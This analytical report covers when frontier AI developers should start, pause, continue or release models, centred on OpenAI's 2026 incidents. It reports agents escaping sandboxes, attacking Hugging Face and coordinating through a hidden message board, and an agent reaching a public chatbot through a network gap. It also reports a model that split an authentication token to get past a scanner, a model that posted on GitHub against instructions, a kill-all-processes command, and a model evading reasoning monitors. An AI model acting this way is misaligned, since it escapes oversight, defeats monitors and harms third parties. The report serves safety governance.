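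Kaplan would track three things alongside the loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, also wants tests of what a model does in an isolated environment, such as whether it respects limits on its access. These measures reflect the danger more directly than the loss does. But testers can't apply Kaplan's first two to a new model until it exists, so those two suit later gates better than the decision to start pre-training.

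At this gate, a predicted loss lower than that of any model the developer has trained before is therefore a warning that the run needs extra conditions. Even without that warning, the developer has to look at the planned RL before deciding that the run doesn't need them. Stein-Perlman would prefer limits on compute or delays to deployment over a limit on capability, partly because companies would keep finding better algorithms while a capability limit held, and could then make a large jump when it ended.

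### How long runs last and what waiting costs

Developers seldom publish the dates of their runs, but two technical reports from 2024 give some idea of how long runs take. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pre-trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 chips. Meta described a 54-day stretch of pre-training for the largest Llama 3 model. Neither report shows how long the most expensive runs of 2026 take. The example schedule allows three months, but anyone setting a gate should ask the developer for the planned length.

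A run can be too long. In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Epoch AI argued that a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and so overtake one that started too early. Suppose both must finish on the same day, and the effective compute available per month grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts t years before the finish then achieves an amount proportional to

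t × e^(−gt).

This is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI concluded that, at the rates chips and algorithms were then improving, runs should last no longer than 14 to 15 months. Ninefold annual growth in effective compute would lower the limit to about five and a half months. If the developer keeps the same chips and its algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit is about eleven months.

The same reasoning shows how much a hold before training delays the end of the run. Suppose a developer waits three months before starting a planned three-month run, while its algorithms improve threefold a year. It can then reach the same effective compute with 2.3 months of training, so it finishes 2.3 months late instead of three. For a twelve-month run, the same wait would delay the finish by only about four days. Waiting therefore causes almost no delay when the planned run is near the maximum sensible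 length, but it causes a long delay for the shorter runs that developers probably use.

Better algorithms shorten the delay only if researchers keep working on them during the hold. If that research stops too, the hold delays the model by the full three months. If the research continues and the developer still trains for the full planned length after the hold, the run will have about 32% more effective compute than first planned. The resulting model will probably be more capable than the one originally planned, so the developer's researchers have to make a new forecast before the run starts.

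### What the forecast file should contain

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at various stages, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield lists eight kinds of information that they could share before a run. The table arranges these, with invented example entries, as a file that a developer could give to whoever approves the start.

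| Entry | Example | Use at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pre-training from month 18 to 21, RL from month 21 | Gives the time left for safeguards and lets testers reserve staff |
| Computation | 8 × 10²⁶ operations | Shows how far the run goes beyond earlier ones |
| Data | Mostly text and code; biological sequences removed; checks for material planted by attackers | Points to particular abilities |
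| Expected capability | Loss of 0.71, with an 80% chance of 0.68 to 0.74; 10% chance of Critical cyber capability by the end of RL | Shows which safeguards may be necessary |
| Monitoring plan | Which checkpoints to test, for what, and which results stop the run | Catches mistakes in the forecast |
| Computing site | Location, owner, power source and total capacity | Shows who is responsible and what attackers might target |
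| Security | Level on RAND's five-point scale, with any gaps | Shows whether the weights will be safe once they exist |
| Testers | Names, resources, and six weeks with the finished model | Shows whether anyone will have time to test it properly |

Belfield asks for an expected capability level. A gate also needs a probability and a date, because the cost-loss rule can't be applied to a phrase such as "approaching the threshold". The file should give separate probabilities for the pre-trained model and for the model after RL, and describe the RL that the forecast assumes. Otherwise a forecaster who expected something like GPT-4o might predict the pre-training loss correctly but badly misjudge the capabilities of a model like o3 after RL.

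A government can also check the entries against one another. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 90 days, they perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the example. A developer that listed the same chips and dates but only 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to explain why its total was about three quarters lower. Belfield suggests a similar comparison between a run's length, its computation, the size of its dataset and its expected capability, and a government should ask about any mismatch.

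Belfield argues that writing the file takes little work compared with the run, since the company should already have the information. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because dates and computation may reveal a company's costs and release plans to its rivals, and details of its security may help attackers. Belfield would let the company say publicly whether its security meets its commitments, and give the full details only to trusted bodies such as its home government. Direct exchanges between competitors could raise problems under competition law, so a government or another third party may have to handle them.

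The developer should keep the file unchanged and compare it with the results after training. One run can show whether the loss fell inside the predicted range and whether the testers got their six weeks, but not whether a 10% forecast was right. After several runs, reviewers would have some idea whose forecasts to trust.

### Start, start smaller, or start with conditions

The developer can start the run if the file gives every serious danger a very low probability, or if the safeguards will be ready in time. The decision is harder when a safeguard is running late.

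The example file includes a 10% chance of Critical cyber capability. If containment and monitoring for RL take six months to build and engineers began in month 17, these safeguards will be ready in month 23. Pre-training could start in month 18 and RL could otherwise start in month 21, so RL has to wait two months. The developer can wait before or after pre-training, and RL begins in month 23 either way.

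If the developer waits before pre-training, its researchers can use two more months of algorithmic progress, which at threefold a year is equivalent to about 20% more effective compute. If it starts at once, testers have a finished pre-trained model two months before RL begins, and engineers can adjust the monitoring to it. For a developer unsure how dangerous the model will be, this evidence will usually be more useful than the extra compute.

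But if the developer starts at once, someone could steal the weights during those two months. A condition on the developer's own RL would not stop a thief from running RL on a stolen copy. If the chance of theft is 1%, and there is a 10% chance that the stolen model would cause a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is $100 million, and the earlier tests would have to be worth more than that. A developer with poor security and a worrying forecast should therefore do its waiting before pre-training, when there are no new weights to steal.

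Starting with a smaller run has limited value. As with the compute contract, halving the computation sets a developer back by just under four months at ninefold annual growth. That delay helps if a safeguard is three months late, provided the developer doesn't make up the difference with more RL. A much smaller run is safer, but the developer would learn little from it. A run a tenth of the full size would be about a year behind, so the model would probably resemble ones the developer has already tested.

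When the weights are secure, the best choice is usually to start the run and place conditions on later stages. The developer can then put its chips to use and base the decision about RL on tests of the pre-trained model as well as a forecast. The conditions should apply if the predicted loss is lower, or the planned amount of RL larger, than in the developer's previous runs. A rule based only on loss would have missed the rise in capability from GPT-4o to o3.

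For the example run, the approval could allow pre-training to start in month 18 but deny the model access to tools until the containment has withstood an attack by hired experts and the monitoring is running. It could also expire if the measured loss fell below 0.68, the bottom of the predicted range, because the forecast behind the approval would no longer describe the model in training.

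## Deciding whether to continue a run already under way

Engineers save checkpoints during a training run, and testers can check any of them for dangerous abilities. Once a run has started, a forecast therefore has to cover only the time until the next test, or until a missing safeguard is ready.

The developer can continue the run, slow it down by giving it fewer chips, hold the next stage, or stop. With half the chips, a run with 40 days left would take 80, giving engineers 40 more days to finish a safeguard. But the model keeps learning, so slowing down helps only while the dangerous ability is still some way off. Holding the next stage makes sense when a safeguard needed for that stage, such as containment for RL, isn't ready. If the model may already be dangerous where it is running, the developer has to stop the run.

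Stopping is easy to reverse because a checkpoint saves the weights, the training software's internal state, and how much of the data the model has seen, so training can resume almost as if it had never stopped. If engineers save a checkpoint every six hours, a sudden stop loses at most six hours of training. They can also return to an older checkpoint if the model has learned something harmful since, but a pause prevents harm only if it comes before first exposure.

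### Gaps between tests

Early safety policies scheduled tests by growth in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* explains that testers would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. An early version of METR's *Common elements* compared the three schedules.

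Schedules like these can leave much of a run untested. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at constant speed, and a test falls due whenever the computation has grown k-fold. If testers examine the model on day 100/k, the next test is not due until day 100. The model therefore trains for

100(1 − 1/k) days

without a required test. That is the worst case. If the run is equally likely to end at any point in the testing cycle, measured in multiples of computation, the average gap at the end is shorter.

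| Test at every | Policy | Longest gap at the end | Average gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold rise | OpenAI, 2023 | 50 days | 28 days |
| 4-fold rise | Anthropic's earlier policy | 75 days | 46 days |
| 6-fold rise | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 83 days | 53 days |

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's shorter testing interval was wiser, provided the company could stick to it. Its example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. A fivefold rise always includes at least two tests at OpenAI's interval and one at Anthropic's, but may include none at Google DeepMind's. According to the assessment, another risky ability could emerge over a threefold rise or less, which could fall entirely between two of Anthropic's tests. This one example is a good reason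 not to assume that models will learn to attack computers slowly, though it does not show how quickly they will learn.

Compute intervals had a second weakness, because an RL run can greatly improve a model without doubling its total computation. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI therefore turned to automated tests that it could repeat more often. In 2026, it added continuous monitoring and then proposed safety documentation for each frontier RL run.

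Frequent tests still leave a delay, because the run continues while testers work. If testers take a copy of the model on day 50 and need ten days, the model in training has had 20% more computation by the time they report. Pausing for five such tests would add 50 days to the run. A developer can instead run quick automated tests often, and pause for a closer look only when one gives a worrying result. If the quick tests come every ten days and take three days, a new ability can go unnoticed for up to 13 days, so the threshold for pausing has to be low enough to allow for that delay.

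Developers might be able to use signs inside a model as a warning between tests. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simpler internal component formed first, a median of 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of training. Forecasts with a margin of 150 steps either way were right for all 15 models held back for checking. The training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. In a 100-day run, 15% would be 15 days, long enough to stop the run but too short to build most safeguards. Frontier developers may get less warning, or none, because the method needs a known precursor, and an ability such as breaking into a network probably depends on many components. The warning time also depends on ordinary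 training settings, since halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. In an artificial language designed to mislead the method, the simple alarm went off for all ten models that could never acquire the ability. Howe found a combination of signals that avoided these false alarms, but only by training many small models, while a developer usually gets one attempt at a frontier run.

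### The July incident and the two-week pause

OpenAI had to decide several times in 2026 whether to continue training. On 20 July, it discovered that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools, were attacking Hugging Face, and it shut them down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox and hundreds had joined the attack. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had also worked together for months before the attack, leaving one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about.

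OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then decided separately when each kind of job could resume. In late July, it also began a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra. Smaller jobs then continued under stricter controls, while the largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold.

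Engineers used the time to isolate risky jobs more firmly from the internet and from one another, reduce what each job could access, and set up continuous simulated attacks. They also extended monitoring, which had concentrated on staff use and frontier RL and had not covered every run that used tools. OpenAI now required it for all RL training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Simple detectors check everything the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

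Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented these measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach. But the pause came soon after the breach, and no published forecast had called for one.

### From the Astra warning to release

In early August, OpenAI tested Astra's ability to write software and attack computers. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It announced this the next day, paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber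 risk.

Many of the paused jobs had still not resumed by 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, so that the people assessing the model could continue. It restarted the largest RL run on 28 August, although some smaller experiments remained paused.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a newer test with 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

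OpenAI therefore restarted its largest run four days before it formally announced that Astra was Critical. It had applied stricter controls since 7 August, so the late formal finding did less harm than it might have. A gate tied to the final designation would have come too late for both the August pause and the restart. The trigger for a decision about training should be the point at which the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous level.

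OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In earlier tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models difficult tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

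The monitoring results were less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. More capable models may therefore weaken one of the main safeguards built during the pause, the monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI greatly expanded during the summer.

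### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training on a search task found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The agent was not supposed to have internet access. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, people stepped in three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run after two and a half hours.

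Under the August rule, staff had 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false. That deadline would have passed about 48 minutes after the escape. If the rule applied and nobody paused the agent before the whole run ended, OpenAI took about an hour and forty minutes too long. Detection was quick, so faster decisions could have saved the most time.

OpenAI stopped training, tests and tool use for its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and its services for outside developers running as normal. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension before training resumed on 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, but an OpenAI manager wrote that day that the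 work "remains stopped", which suggests the pause had begun earlier.

Before restarting, OpenAI required proof that it had closed the gap and a further round of simulated attacks. These requirements are a better condition for restarting than a fixed number of days. The company also abandoned the affected run. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape, and that OpenAI planned to start a new run with more alignment training. A checkpoint preserves a model's unwanted behaviours along with its abilities, so resuming from the last one would have kept whatever led the agent to escape.

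Training and staff use resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier training now had no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several independent layers of isolation. The company's strongest models attacked these layers to look for weaknesses and found ways out of isolated environments, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

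Three weeks after the restart, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The September pause had therefore closed a known gap but had not secured the system against all other attacks. OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

In November, OpenAI shortened the time between an order to stop a run and the stop itself. Under the new rules, a research job must stop producing model output within 35 seconds of the order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. The automatic stop matters more, because the 35-second limit does not shorten the time people spend discussing whether to give the order.

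### How much warning OpenAI had

The table compares the first firm evidence with the date of each exposure or decision.

| Exposure or decision | First firm evidence | Date of exposure or decision | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 20 July | By 20 July | None |
| Astra trains with possibly Critical ability | 6 August | Already under way | None |
| Restart of the largest RL run | 6 August | 28 August | 22 days |
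| Public release of Astra | 6 August | 3 September | 28 days |
| Agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | None |

OpenAI had time before the restart and the release only because it controlled both dates. The work before the restart took up to 39 days, counting from the discovery of the attack on 20 July, and the September pause added 11 more. Reach is zero for a run already using tools, so the warning needed equals the preparation time. OpenAI would have needed at least 39 days' warning to avoid interrupting its RL training, and probably more, because the first round of work left a gap.

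OpenAI had an earlier sign in February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, about six months before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It strengthened its protections against misuse with each later release. A rule that also started the containment work in February would have allowed more than four times the 39 days, without anyone having to forecast the month a Critical model would arrive.

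OpenAI prepared earlier for biological risks. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level in biology, it described the safeguards, outside help and extra tests it was preparing. In the cyber case, it had a precursor but did not finish containment in time.

### Safety documentation before a run continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines under which no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases a long-term aim, because new abilities at each level make AI models harder to analyse.

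According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover three kinds of safeguard:

- For alignment, staff and automated tools review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- For containment, engineers protect the sandbox and the systems around it, attack them regularly, and keep records that nobody can alter.
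- For monitoring, the system must detect known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone other than the document's author then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real figure would be lower because the reviewers will read the same document and may make the same mistakes. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account.

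The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety in performance reviews. Internal overseers and auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it must investigate the cause, inform anyone affected and publish the findings. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them.

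The guidelines replace a compute-based schedule with a requirement for evidence about safeguards, which is a clear improvement for RL. But the three areas that 卜 describes do not include a dated forecast of what the model will be able to do by the end of the approved period, and containment that works today may fail against the same model after another month of training.

Suppose the company approves a run for 30 days at a time, and writing, dissent and review take 10 days. The team has to begin the next document on day 20 of each period, using a checkpoint from that day. The evidence is 10 days old when the new period begins and 40 days old when it ends. The team should therefore forecast the model's abilities over those 40 days and list the test results that would end the approval early. For example, the team might estimate a 5% chance that the model will learn to defeat its containment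 in that time, and require an automatic stop if the model passes a test that is much easier than defeating containment.

### What a pause costs

Chip time is the easiest part of the cost to estimate. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day.

The period from 20 September to 1 October is 12 days, counting both dates, which would cost about $58 million on a cluster of this size. Using Radar Digital's count of 11 days, the cost would be $53 million. OpenAI has not said how many chips were idle. The developer may owe rent whether it trains or not, so the hourly price here represents the value of the lost computing time. If other work on the same chips recovers half that value, the cost falls to $29 million.

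Delaying a new model can cost more than leaving the chips idle. Suppose the model would add $10 million a day in profit. If its successor still arrives on a fixed date, a 12-day pause loses $120 million. If every later model also slips by 12 days, the model earns the same profit 12 days later. At 10% annual interest, that delay loses only about $12 million on a full year's profit, but the loss recurs with each successor. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the September pause, so the pause could only have delayed revenue from future models.

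The developer may also lose part of its lead. At ninefold annual growth in effective compute, a rival that continues through a 12-day pause increases its effective compute by about 7%. If the paused developer was 90 days ahead, it is now 78 days ahead. The financial cost depends on how many customers switch and do not return. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively, and that it now wants developers to adopt shared limits so that a careful company is not alone in stopping.

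At least one of OpenAI's rivals also slowed down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment, which it blamed on incorrectly configured networks. 北京商报 reports that it later froze some RL environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. These measures probably reduced the lead OpenAI lost to Anthropic in September.

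The total cost of a pause of d days, in millions of dollars, is

4.8d(1 − u) + Rd + S,

where u is the share of the chips' value that other work recovers, R is the lost profit per day, and S is the lasting loss to rivals. With 12 days, half the value recovered, $10 million a day in lost profit and $50 million lost to rivals, the total is about $199 million. If the pause would prevent a $10 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds about 2%. Counting only the chips, at their full price, gives 0.6%, so the smaller figure makes a pause look too easy to justify. For a $300 billion loss, the threshold on the full cost is still only 0.07%.

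Abandoning a run usually costs more than pausing it. If the developer scraps a run on this cluster after 30 days, repeating those days uses another $144 million of chip time. Returning to a checkpoint from day 20 reduces that to $48 million, but only helps if the problem began after day 20. More frequent tests make it easier to tell when the problem began, which reduces the cost of a stop.

Investigations and permanent safeguards add to the cost. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the investigation of the July attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That equals about one to three days on the example cluster. OpenAI said the overhead of its new monitoring is roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce output) being monitored, though it varies substantially between jobs.

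Monitoring adds less than 20% to a whole training run because only part of the work is inference. If inference makes up 70% of an RL run, monitoring adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. A 100-day run on the same chips would then take 114 days and cost an extra $67 million. The developer could instead spend the same money on 14,000 more chips and finish on time. Either way, monitoring one run would use slightly more chip time than the 12-day pause. Preventing one two-week pause per run would save as much chip time as monitoring uses, and any harm prevented outside the company would be a further gain.

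## Deciding on staff use and public release

Once a developer has trained a model, testers can measure its abilities instead of predicting them from earlier models. The developer must then decide whether employees may use the model in their daily work and whether to offer it to anyone else.

### Why staff use needs its own gate

A single check just before release would come too late for some hazards, although it would be simpler. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release suits products that do most of their harm when customers use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it, because someone may steal the weights or an employee may misuse the model.

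Staff use also gives a model access that it did not have in training. 日本時事新聞 reports that at OpenAI the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. A misaligned model could, for example, weaken the code that monitors it. Public release adds users who try to make the model do harm.

A check at release would miss models that are never meant to be released. OpenAI, for example, did not plan to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face.

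### The gap between first use and release

Developers seldom announce when employees start using a model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* estimates that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Most of the available dates give only a minimum length for this period. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used AI to collect the dates on which outside testers received models, and checked some of the results by hand. Employees could probably use a model by the time outsiders could test it.

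| Model | Earliest documented date | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025: METR receives a version | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025: UK government testers start | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026: Apollo Research receives a version | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026: available inside Anthropic | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | At least 6 weeks |
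| OpenAI's long-running model | By May 2026: OpenAI announces a mathematical result from it | Still limited to staff on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |

The real gaps for GPT-5 and the two Opus models were probably longer, since companies usually test a model themselves before handing it to outsiders.

In the example schedule, staff use starts in month 24 and public release follows in month 26. Suppose monitoring for staff use takes three months to build. If the developer discovers the need for it at the release review in month 26, the monitoring will be ready in month 29, five months after employees began using the model. To have it ready by month 24, engineers must start in month 21, when RL begins.

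### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it behaved in ways that none of the company's tests had revealed.

In one internal evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but shutting the model down would not have undone the publication, because other contestants had already seen the method and six later record entries cite the submission.

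On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access. Its engineers turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless alone. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

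That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter computing environments belonging to other employees. A reviewer deciding whether to restore access should grade such actions by the damage they would have done if they had worked.

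Short tests are especially likely to miss failures like these. If a model has a 0.1% chance of trying to break out in each hour of work, a one-hour test has a 0.1% chance of showing it. A task that runs for a week has a chance of

1 − 0.999^168 ≈ 15%.

Limited staff use provides the missing hours, but a small trial can't rule out rare failures. If n independent sessions pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean sessions, that limit is 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 failures a day if the public runs a million sessions daily. If 5,000 employees each run ten sessions a day for a month, that makes 1.5 million sessions, and if none fails, the limit drops to two in a million. These limits hold only if the monitors notice every failure and staff use the model much as customers will. Staff use reveals little about misuse,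 because employees seldom try to build weapons with the model.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life cycle into research, staff use and release stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

Before staff use, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and whether monitors could detect unsafe actions. According to 日本時事新聞, some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would act in the same situations. The company installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. Employees who use Codex must generally also run a tool that refers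 risky actions to them for a decision. OpenAI monitors all the model's output during staff use, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the safeguards with an automated system, and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

These reviews can delay a model. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring. But OpenAI runs the checks itself, apart from outside testing of the most capable models. The checks also focus on what the model does on the day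 of the review, although engineers may give it new tools a week later.

### How to approve staff use

A developer can reduce this problem by approving staff use in steps and making each approval expire. For example, it could start with 50 employees for two weeks and not let the model change the code that trains or monitors models. Further training would need a new approval, as would any increase in the number of users, the length of tasks or the model's permissions. After any attempt to evade a restriction, the developer would pause access until engineers had replayed the incident with a fix in place. The forecast then has to cover only the two weeks until the next approval.

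The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) surveyed developers about other safeguards that belong in such an approval. Companies can keep records of all staff use for at least 30 days. They can also give only employees with a research need access to versions of the model that never refuse requests, and only for a limited time.

Delaying staff use costs the company some productivity. Suppose the model would make 3,000 technical employees 5% more productive, and each produces work worth $2 million a year. A one-month delay then costs

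3,000 × 0.05 × $2 million ÷ 12 = $25 million.

If the delay would prevent a $1 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds 2.5%. But if the delay also pushes the release back a month, at $10 million a day in lost profit, the cost rises to $325 million and the threshold to 32.5%. The committee should therefore ask whether the delay would move the release date. If the developer can use the month for outside testing that it would have done later, the delay may cost little more than the lost productivity.

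### What testers can learn in days, weeks and months

Outside testers usually get a few days to three weeks with a model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Of the 2025 and 2026 models that miclchen lists, GPT-5 was the one outside testers had the longest documented access to. METR received it four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it.

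| Time | What testers can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Whether the model does much better on tests that already exist | UK government testers had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| One to three weeks | How far experts can push the model on dangerous tasks | METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 |
| Months | Whether training encourages bad behaviour, and whether it appears in real work | Apollo Research plans to spend four months inside OpenAI |

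Testing periods appear to have become shorter. Outsiders began testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in 2024. Two years later, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. The trend is uncertain because the list includes only cases whose length was disclosed, and early testers may have worked on GPT-4o only occasionally.

The effect of a short testing period is clearer with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received the first version 12 days before launch and decided not to provide a formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments. A release committee should treat the lack of an assessment as missing evidence, not as a pass. It can also ask testers to develop their experiments on the previous model, so that they can spend their time with the new one running them.

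Even a long test period leaves gaps if everyone uses the same method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to expose bad behaviour.

OpenAI's new arrangement gives outside assessors more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models are undermining the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Starting in early December, Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff can use. It will also see the reasoning those models write out before they answer.

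This will help the public judge released models more than it will help them judge staff use. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it cannot publish results about models used only internally, although the board's safety committee will receive the full findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-like access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other safety researchers.

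A four-month study also takes too long to help decide whether to release a particular model. OpenAI went from the first Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about eleven weeks. Apollo's findings will probably be most useful for changing the tests and rules that apply to later models.

### What still has to be forecast about a finished model

Developers can forecast fairly well how often a finished model will misbehave in familiar situations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses earlier conversations to estimate how a new model will behave after launch. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI tried it on about 1.3 million conversations and that the median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a prediction of 12 failures per 100,000 conversations would mean the true figure was 8 or 18. Half the predictions would be further off, but the method is still accurate enough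 to decide how many people should review alerts.

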